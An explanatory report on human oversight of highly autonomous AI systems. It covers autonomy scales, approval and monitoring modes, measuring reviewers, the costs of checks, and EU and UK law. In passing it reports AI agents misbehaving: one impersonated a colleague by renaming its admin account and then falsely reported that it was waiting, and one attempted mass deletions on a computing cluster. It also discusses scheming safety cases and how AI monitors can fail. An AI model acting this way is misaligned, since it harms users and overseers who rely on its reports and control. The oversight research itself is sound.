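# Human oversight of highly autonomous AI systems: what people are asked to check and what they can check

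## What does it mean for people to oversee a highly autonomous AI system?

Human oversight of AI covers the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, judge its outputs or actions, and correct, stop or override it. Much of the vocabulary comes from decades of earlier research on people who watch over aircraft, nuclear plants and production lines. High autonomy is a newer difficulty, because many AI systems now carry out long series of steps or decisions without a person directing each one. Some assess benefit claims or job applications in bulk. Others are AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or using websites. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering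 work at any one time in August 2026.

A company running 30,000 AI agents can truthfully say that people oversee them even though nobody watches each one, because "oversight" may mean anything from approving every command to reading a weekly sample of logs.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

In the 1970s the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) extended it to automation in general. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts without waiting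 for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and does so only if it chooses to at level 9. At level 10 it makes all the decisions and ignores the person.

The small step from level 5 to level 6 matters a lot for oversight. If the person is distracted, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

The same model divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. For example, a benefits office might let software collect a claimant's records and calculate an income figure on its own, but leave the decision to a caseworker, who would then rely on a figure that nobody had checked.

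*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a shorter scale, which ranks agents by the role left to the user. Its example is a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on the agent's plans and drafts but may be unable to take over the work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it needs a password, meets a problem it cannot solve, or reaches an action that requires sign-off. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

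The model, the tools and the request stay the same at all five levels. The main argument behind the levels is that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that even a very capable agent can stop and ask before each action. Usage data give this some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, whereas growth in capability alone should have produced a jump at each new model release.

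A level number on one of these scales means little without the scale's definitions. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent can be at level 4, with every risky action approved, and no human involved. Labels also differ between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes one in which the "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human, and the agent leads. Companies do use such scales. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February 2026, on a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

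### Approving, monitoring and supervising

Approving each action gives a person the most control, at least in theory. The system proposes a step and waits for the person to approve it before proceeding. Claude Code works this way by default. Waiting for approval slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time idle, waiting for human input.

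A person can also oversee a system by watching it run and stopping it when something looks wrong, so that it doesn't have to wait for approval. Claude Code users move towards this approach as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share passed 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent rather than a loss of care. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. In 32 percent of cases they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17 percent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing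 too much.

People are even less directly involved when they supervise through rules, samples and audits. They set rules in advance, such as which files an agent may edit or which claims it must pass to a human, and later examine a selection of its work, often chosen by software. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. Those readers have to trust the filter that picked the 50. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, warns that when developers use AI to oversee AI, humans may struggle to verify the oversight system itself.

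Supervision from a distance can catch problems that case-by-case approval misses. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before an output takes effect. That is true for a single case, but a person who reviews cases one at a time will rarely notice that a system refuses one group of applicants more often than another. An audit of a few thousand decisions might reveal the pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes several layers of oversight: real-time overseers who correct individual outputs, a systemic layer that looks for faults across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system, and a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts.

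### Who the overseers are

The overseer is often the user, such as a programmer watching a coding agent. Organisations also assign staff such as caseworkers, passport officers and IT administrators to run a system or act on its outputs. Specialist reviewers examine particular outputs and accept or reject them, as a senior radiologist does when auditing diagnoses made with AI. Managers seldom look at outputs, but they set staffing and targets and can suspend the system.

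*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of reviewers. Domain experts can judge whether an answer is right, and oversight experts are trained to spot AI failures. One person does not always have both kinds of knowledge.

One person can hold several roles, however. Gaube and colleagues point out that a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrules its mistakes is both user and overseer. Combining roles requires fewer staff, but the duties can conflict, as they may for a recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings. Adding overseers also carries a risk. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example with two designated overseers, they found that each might leave the checking to the other.

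### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it (causal power), she knows about the danger and the remedy (epistemic access), she can carry the action out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions).

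A caseworker in a benefits office might use an AI system that reads each claimant's documents and recommends payment or refusal. She reviews the recommendations before they take effect. In one case, the system recommends refusing a man because it has counted a large, one-off insurance payout on his bank statement as monthly income. Her review is meant to catch such errors, but it can fail in four ways.

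- **No power to change the outcome.** She spots the mistake and clicks "disagree". The click adds a note to the file, and the refusal letter goes out anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option. A working override button that stays open for only a few seconds may be no better.
- **No access to the relevant information.** Her screen shows the recommendation and a confidence score but not the bank statement. She does not need to know everything about the system or the claimant, only enough to recognise the error and know what to do about it.
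- **No self-control.** In the technical sense meant here, this is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. The statement is open in front of her, but she is exhausted and her attention has gone. Strength of character has little to do with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a monitoring job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **No fitting intentions.** She sees the error and could fix it. But every override requires a written report, and her manager counts closed cases, so she lets it go. The EDPS adds another motive: operators may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to have been right.

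The conditions can also fail together. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can weaken all of them except causal power.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible for an outcome. It follows that a caseworker whose button does not work or whose screen is blank is not responsible for the refusal, whatever her job description says. Putting her in that position gives the organisation someone to blame but does not protect the claimant.

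These definitions work well as a checklist for finding out why a review failed, but they are less useful for predicting failures. They require "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions without specifying how much is sufficient. The vagueness is deliberate, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool demand different things. As a result, almost any missed error can be attributed afterwards to insufficient access or a lapse of self-control. Finding out how often a given caseworker will catch a misread bank statement requires measurement.

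### Oversight on paper and oversight in practice

Suppose the office's policy requires a caseworker to examine all 1,000 recommendations that the system produces each week. This is the designed oversight, meaning the checking that a law, policy or product design assigns to people. The office employs two caseworkers, and each can properly examine 200 recommendations a week, so its review capacity is 400. One of them spends half the week answering phones, so the oversight achieved is 300 recommendations a week, although the policy document shows only the requirement to examine 1,000.

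Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give the shortfall a name in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper about companies that use AI to develop AI. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that a process needs and the oversight that people actually achieve. Capacity, in their account, includes understanding as well as labour and tools, and it may go unused: an organisation can have the people and the expertise and still forgo the checking because of cost or negligence. In the benefits office, if all 1,000 files need a check, the gap is 700. Hiring a third caseworker would help. Taking the second one off the phones would close 100 of it at once. (Counting files is a simplification, since a caseworker who opens a file without understanding it has not overseen much.)

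How much oversight a process *needs* is harder to determine, because people differ on how much delay and expense they will accept for a given level of safety. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking whether the need rises or falls. Automation can free staff to check more, and AI systems leave detailed logs that human workers do not. But automation also produces more output to check, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognise a mistake. Staff may also use the freed time for other work, such as building more capable systems, which then need more oversight.

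### Measuring how well a reviewer does

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the search for faulty outputs as a problem of signal detection, a framework that psychologists use for any task in which someone must pick out a signal from noise. The basic measures come from a two-by-two count. Suppose a caseworker reviews one batch of 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong:

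| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker rejects it | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Caseworker accepts it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. The caseworker catches 30 of the 50 errors among the items she reviews, a detection rate of 60 percent. She also wrongly rejects 95 of the 950 correct recommendations, a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

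Whether her work helps depends on what happens to the 125 files she rejects. If a colleague re-examines them and settles each one correctly, only the 20 errors she missed remain, and the final error rate is 2 percent. If each rejection just reverses the system's recommendation, she corrects 30 errors but introduces 95 new ones, and the final error rate is 11.5 percent, more than double the rate without her.

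If rejecting an output simply reverses it, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors improves on this system only if her false alarm rate stays below about 3.2 percent. For a more reliable system with an error rate of 1 percent, the limit drops to about 0.6 percent, so a reviewer can more easily do harm. Becoming stricter does not solve the problem, because a stricter reviewer generally catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. To improve both rates at once, she needs better information or more skill.

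A detection rate also applies only to the files someone reviewed. If the office examines 300 of the week's 1,000 files, and the 50 errors are spread evenly among them, the reviewed files contain 15 errors. A caseworker with a 60 percent detection rate catches 9 of those, or 18 percent of the week's errors.

The office also can't calculate these rates from its own records, because they list the 20 missed errors as approvals, just like the 855 correct ones. Someone has to determine independently which outputs were wrong. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies do this after the fact, by recording what share of AI-generated work proves defective at each level of human checking. They expect this to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend companies start with.

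## Why do systems built to act alone still include human checks?

Many developers who could let an agent run alone choose to stop it every few steps. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, concentrating on the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about autonomy, 68 percent had an agent that ran at most ten steps before it needed a person, and 47 percent had one that ran fewer than five.

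Pan and colleagues also report that 74 percent of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 31 people answered the question and they could choose several methods. So 74 percent used human judgement, but not necessarily as their main method, and 52 percent used a language model as a judge, usually alongside people. "Evaluation" also covers checks during development as well as checks on live output.

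The interviews show more clearly what the checks are for. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in a fixed order, and its errors may go unnoticed until someone loses money or a patient's approval is late. Another team's agent suggests fixes for live computer systems, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside a sealed test environment.

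Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates, partly because respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date, though the reasons for having checks are less dated.

### Errors that testing and undoing do not cover

An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps can produce ten billion different sequences. Nobody can test them all, and real agents have far more than ten actions to choose from.

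*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic then improved the system and added a second agent as "CEO", and results in the company's offices improved substantially. When the Wall Street Journal tried the improved version in its own offices, Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The success in Anthropic's offices did not carry over to the Journal's, presumably because the new users made requests that the old ones hadn't.

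Some actions do lasting damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back. Restoring an agent doesn't undo its payments either, and the agent may make them a second time.

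Wang and colleagues also had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or a policy, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Permanent damage was a less common obstacle.

Because testing has gaps and some damage is permanent, these systems need a check, though not necessarily a human one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude once tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units a computing cluster uses to run programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A second AI model flagged the commands before they ran.

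### Wishes that the instructions leave out

A second model cannot supply a preference the user never stated. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family of four that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes.

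The question did not specify how to handle the aquarium's ticket prices, which varied from day to day. Three participants noticed, and they wanted different calculations: an average, the maximum, or weekend prices only. The aquarium also had separate prices for Washington residents, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants caught this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Even an agent that was better at browsing could not have found out from the aquarium's website where the family lived.

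Users also change their minds during a task. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants added dishes to a food order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format after seeing the output. When a restaurant's website caused problems, one participant switched to comparing several vendors. Another needed every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, received five of the six, and decided that five was "probably good enough". Approval at the start cannot cover what a user decides later. When Magentic-UI stopped to ask permission for an action, several participants wanted to propose an alternative but could only accept or reject the action.

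### Who answers for the result, and who demands control

According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user is responsible for whatever the company's browser agent does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. OpenAI similarly tells teams that they are still responsible for the recommendations and approvals in work that ChatGPT prepares.

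Users who will have to pay for a mistaken purchase have good reason to want a confirmation button. Vendors do too, because the button helps shift blame to the user. Under the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, a user who clicks "confirm" is responsible, and can fairly be blamed, only if she could see what was wrong and could stop it. Responsibility for an agent is harder to assign among businesses, because one company may develop the model, another build it into a product and a third put it to use. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. A named approver gives everyone a person to ask, and some laws require one.

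Customers also want control. OpenAI's sales page *Scale your team with workspace agents* advertises approval gates, access controls and activity logs for administrators. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says its agent takes no important action in a connected tool without the user's approval. Sales material is only indirect evidence of demand, but companies rarely advertise features that slow a product down unless buyers ask for them.

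Politicians have made the same demand. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a compact on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Donald Trump, by contrast, has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

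Burnham's call is evidence that elected leaders see human control as something the public is owed, but not that human checks catch errors. His main worry was AI that builds better AI without human direction, which is very different from an agent buying tickets. A designer can't use his principle to decide where to put a confirmation button.

### Where designers place the checks

Few designers now put a check in front of every action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code still asks by default before most actions for Enterprise customers and people who use an API key. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start in "auto mode", in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The remaining human checks tend to come at four points.

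A Claude Code user can ask to review a plan before the agent changes anything. The agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves it. The user can rewrite the plan and, when approving it, choose whether to review each later edit or leave the rest to auto mode. An early check makes sense because Wang and colleagues found that, in the median failed run, the error entered 18 percent of the way through and the visible symptom came much later. But the largest group of errors, 34 of 95, began while the agent was carrying out an operation, and a person who had read only the plan would not have seen them.

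Designers also have systems ask for confirmation just before a consequential action. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT is designed to ask before it does anything that may be hard to undo or that creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. The user should then check the website, the recipient, the dates and the price. Google aims to have its browser agent ask before it sends messages, submits forms, changes the user's data or schedules events. Mistral's simpler rule covers anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system. A broad rule like this interrupts people more often, but a narrower one requires someone to predict which actions will matter, and that person might not have thought to include renaming an account.

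For the most sensitive steps, the agent stops and the person does the work. Google's agent may ask the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. OpenAI's cloud browser launched without the ability to sign in to websites or make payments, so it stops when a task needs either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product, since withdrawn, that handed its browser to the user for logins and took no screenshots while the user typed. A handover therefore protects passwords as well as preventing mistakes, and it is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "yes".

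Finally, people review finished work. In one Claude Code mode, the agent edits files freely and the user reviews the changes afterwards. Anthropic describes engineers at Nuro, one of its customers, who leave research agents running overnight and review the resulting code in the morning. By default, the classifier in auto mode stops Claude from merging a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that no human has approved. A single review at the end can cover hours of work, but it can't stop an email that the agent has already sent.

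### What each check costs

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls requiring approval for every file change and command a safe default, but says this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

Most of the time that human checks add can come from the agent waiting for a response. Suppose a job would take a programmer two hours, and an agent can do it in 20 minutes but asks for permission 12 times. If she sits at the screen and answers each request in 30 seconds, the job takes 26 minutes, but she gets little else done. If she works on something else and takes five minutes to notice and answer each request, the job takes 80 minutes, and the agent saves 40 minutes instead of the 100 it would save without the requests.

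Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25 percent more pull requests. The comparison was not randomised, and the keenest programmers may have switched first. More pull requests also mean more code to review.

A three-minute wait for human approval matters little when the work is not urgent. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66 percent of respondents accepted response times of minutes or longer. Many of the agents did background work, and the interviewed teams said the agents were still about ten times faster than people.

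The value of a check also depends on how much damage an error would do. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches half of all errors. If an error would take ten minutes to repair, the check saves time only if the agent gets more than one in five such actions wrong. If the repair would take 1,000 hours, the check saves time if the agent gets more than one in 30,000 wrong. Waiting time and false alarms would raise both thresholds. This is a good reason to have people confirm payments and deletions but not every file edit. Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

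People may also pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, although this may be because plans contain more to disagree with.

### Would better-aligned models make the checks unnecessary?

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. If a model reliably does so, checks catch fewer errors and eventually aren't worth the time they take. At one error in 100,000 actions, spending a minute checking each action would take more time than it saves, even if each mistake took 1,000 hours to repair. This objection to human checks is right about many of them, and the change to Claude Code's default shows that some are already being removed.

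But someone has to establish the error rate first, which is hard when the rate is low. To be about 95 percent confident that an agent errs less than once in 30,000 actions, a developer needs roughly 90,000 error-free trials in conditions that resemble real use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

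Several of the reasons for human checks would also apply to a perfectly aligned agent. It still would not know where the aquarium visitors live, or what they will want to eat once they have seen the menu. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to remain critical as models improve, because users' ideas of a correct result are subjective and shift during the task. An aligned agent could ask the user, and participants in their study wanted more clarifying questions, preferably gathered into one interruption. These questions are still human checks, but the agent decides when they happen.

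Alignment does not determine who pays for a mistaken purchase either, and Burnham's "always" applies to well-behaved systems too. Better models will probably keep reducing the number of routine approvals, but they are much less likely to replace the checks in which people say what they want or accept responsibility for a result.

### Do human checks lend unearned confidence?

A check that misses most errors can still reassure people who know it exists. This false reassurance is most dangerous when a developer relies on human review to argue that a system is safe.

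Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need to understand its own situation and to hide its actions as effectively as the most skilled humans can, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it could do neither. For the claim about hiding actions, DeepMind compared the model with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so it should also stop an AI that is no stealthier than the people it has stopped.

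*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes a search for weaknesses in this argument that took about four person-months. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the comparison "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling, and concluded that the comparison was an intuitive analogy.

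They also offered counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the faulty change got through the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

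Even if oversight of employees worked well, it might not work for AI. Barrett and colleagues write that AI systems act faster than employees and can produce more output than people can realistically review. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being caught. And if AI systems help write the software that monitors AI, the monitoring is no longer an independent safeguard.

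This is a strong criticism of the argument, but it does not show that oversight at DeepMind fails. The reviewers set out to find flaws in the safety case and had little contact with the company. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. DeepMind had itself listed several of the same weaknesses.

Better tools do not always make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to twelve people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The size of these effects is uncertain with so few participants, but the results are worrying for anyone who treats a reviewer's confidence as a sign of safety.

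Human checks are still worth keeping where the damage would be severe, even if a reviewer catches only a third of the dangerous actions. But a developer should describe and test human review before counting it as a safeguard. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not specified who reviews what, with what authority, or how quickly reviewers can intervene. They ask developers to provide those details, along with logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the controls operated in the setting the safety case covers.

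## What do laws require of human overseers?

Laws on human oversight of AI usually specify who does the checking and what powers they have, but rarely how many errors they must catch. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose and hardly at all on its autonomy. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing benefit claims. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and brings in AI that serves as a safety component in the products they cover. Neither list includes software development, so the oversight duties usually don't apply to a coding agent that works unattended all night, though they do apply to a simple program that ranks job applicants.

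### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, but nobody has to look at every output.

The provider must also supply the system in a form that lets the assigned overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the benefits office, where software recommends whether to pay each claimant, the overseers are the caseworkers.

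Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it goes wrong. The provider has to tell the office if it knows that the software sometimes counts a one-off insurance payout as monthly income.

Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This clause is odd because it requires a state of mind, although the harm comes from behaviour. A provider could plausibly comply by adding a paragraph to the manual and a warning to the screen. A caseworker could read and agree with both, and still accept whatever the system recommends.

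Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. This is hard when a screen shows "0.9" beside a refusal with no explanation of whether that means nine in ten such refusals are right.

Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A "disagree" button that only adds a note to the file would not meet this requirement.

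Overseers must also be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. This is easy for the benefits software, since staff can process claims by hand. An agent halfway through a batch of payments is harder to stop safely, because some claimants will have their money and others won't. Where appropriate, a system should also have built-in limits that it cannot override, according to *Recital 73*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of part of the Act's preamble.

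These clauses cover Sterz and colleagues' four conditions unevenly. The clauses on overriding and stopping the system provide causal power, and those on understanding and interpretation provide epistemic access. Only the automation bias clause touches on self-control, and no clause deals with an overseer's motives. A provider could do little about motives, since it doesn't employ the caseworkers.

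### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second reviewer can help a lot if the two reviewers work independently. Suppose each catches 60 percent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of true ones. A false match gets through only if both miss it, which happens 16 percent of the time, so together they catch 84 percent. They also wrongly reject 19 percent of true matches. If both see the same blurry photograph beside the same high confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second reviewer will help less.

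The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the settings where a false match can do the most damage. Under Article 26, police still may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match from recorded footage.

### What the deployer has to do

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as the benefits office. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

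If the caseworker's screen doesn't show the bank statement, the provider is probably at fault, but if the screen works and the office has her answering phones half the week, the office is at fault. The division isn't always this clear, because Article 14 lets a provider build a safeguard into the product, identify one for the deployer to put in place, or do both, and a provider may prefer writing an instruction to redesigning a screen.

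Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not mention caseloads, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An office that can examine only a fraction of its system's recommendations might breach the requirement to give overseers "necessary support", but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Lawmakers said this was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has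 been published* (2026).

The regulation does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but some systems will stay outside them for longer, or permanently. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties don't apply to the tool, and the company can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to Annex I products whose own safety laws give at least equal protection. Machinery moves to a separate regime, which is to include equivalent requirements by August 2028.

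The same regulation weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which already applies and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to "take measures to support the development" of it, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council say the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

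The change is smaller than it looks, because a European Commission question-and-answer document already said under the old wording that employers had no obligation to measure what their employees knew. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that contractors who operate AI on a company's behalf are still covered. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will still require competent and trained overseers. Until December 2027, though, an employer whose staff check an AI hiring tool has only the softer duty under the Act.

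### Data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The National Law Review explains that an organisation may still make such decisions under certain conditions, such as when the person consents or a contract makes them necessary. The article doesn't apply if a human is part of the process. This gives organisations a reason to add one, and doing so costs least if that person accepts every decision.

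Regulators have tried to prevent token human review. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Someone who routinely applies a system's profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The Dutch regulator later drafted *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a tool for organisations that want to design human review that can influence the result.

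SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will meet their payments, and lenders use the scores to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders made decisions. In December 2023, the EU's highest court (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret the article.

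The judgment means that a bank employee's signature doesn't necessarily make a decision human. It is less clear how much the bank must rely on the score to count as relying on it "strongly". A regulator could count how often loan officers depart from the score, but a low figure could mean either that they are rubber-stamping it or that the score is good.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

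Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules on these decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant, solely automated decision about someone must tell them about it, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

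For many decisions, human involvement can now begin after the computer has decided. According to the Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, this removes the right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records.

The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. A minister can make regulations to settle particular cases, under the Act's part on *Data protection and privacy*. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, updated its draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) and consulted on it until the end of May.

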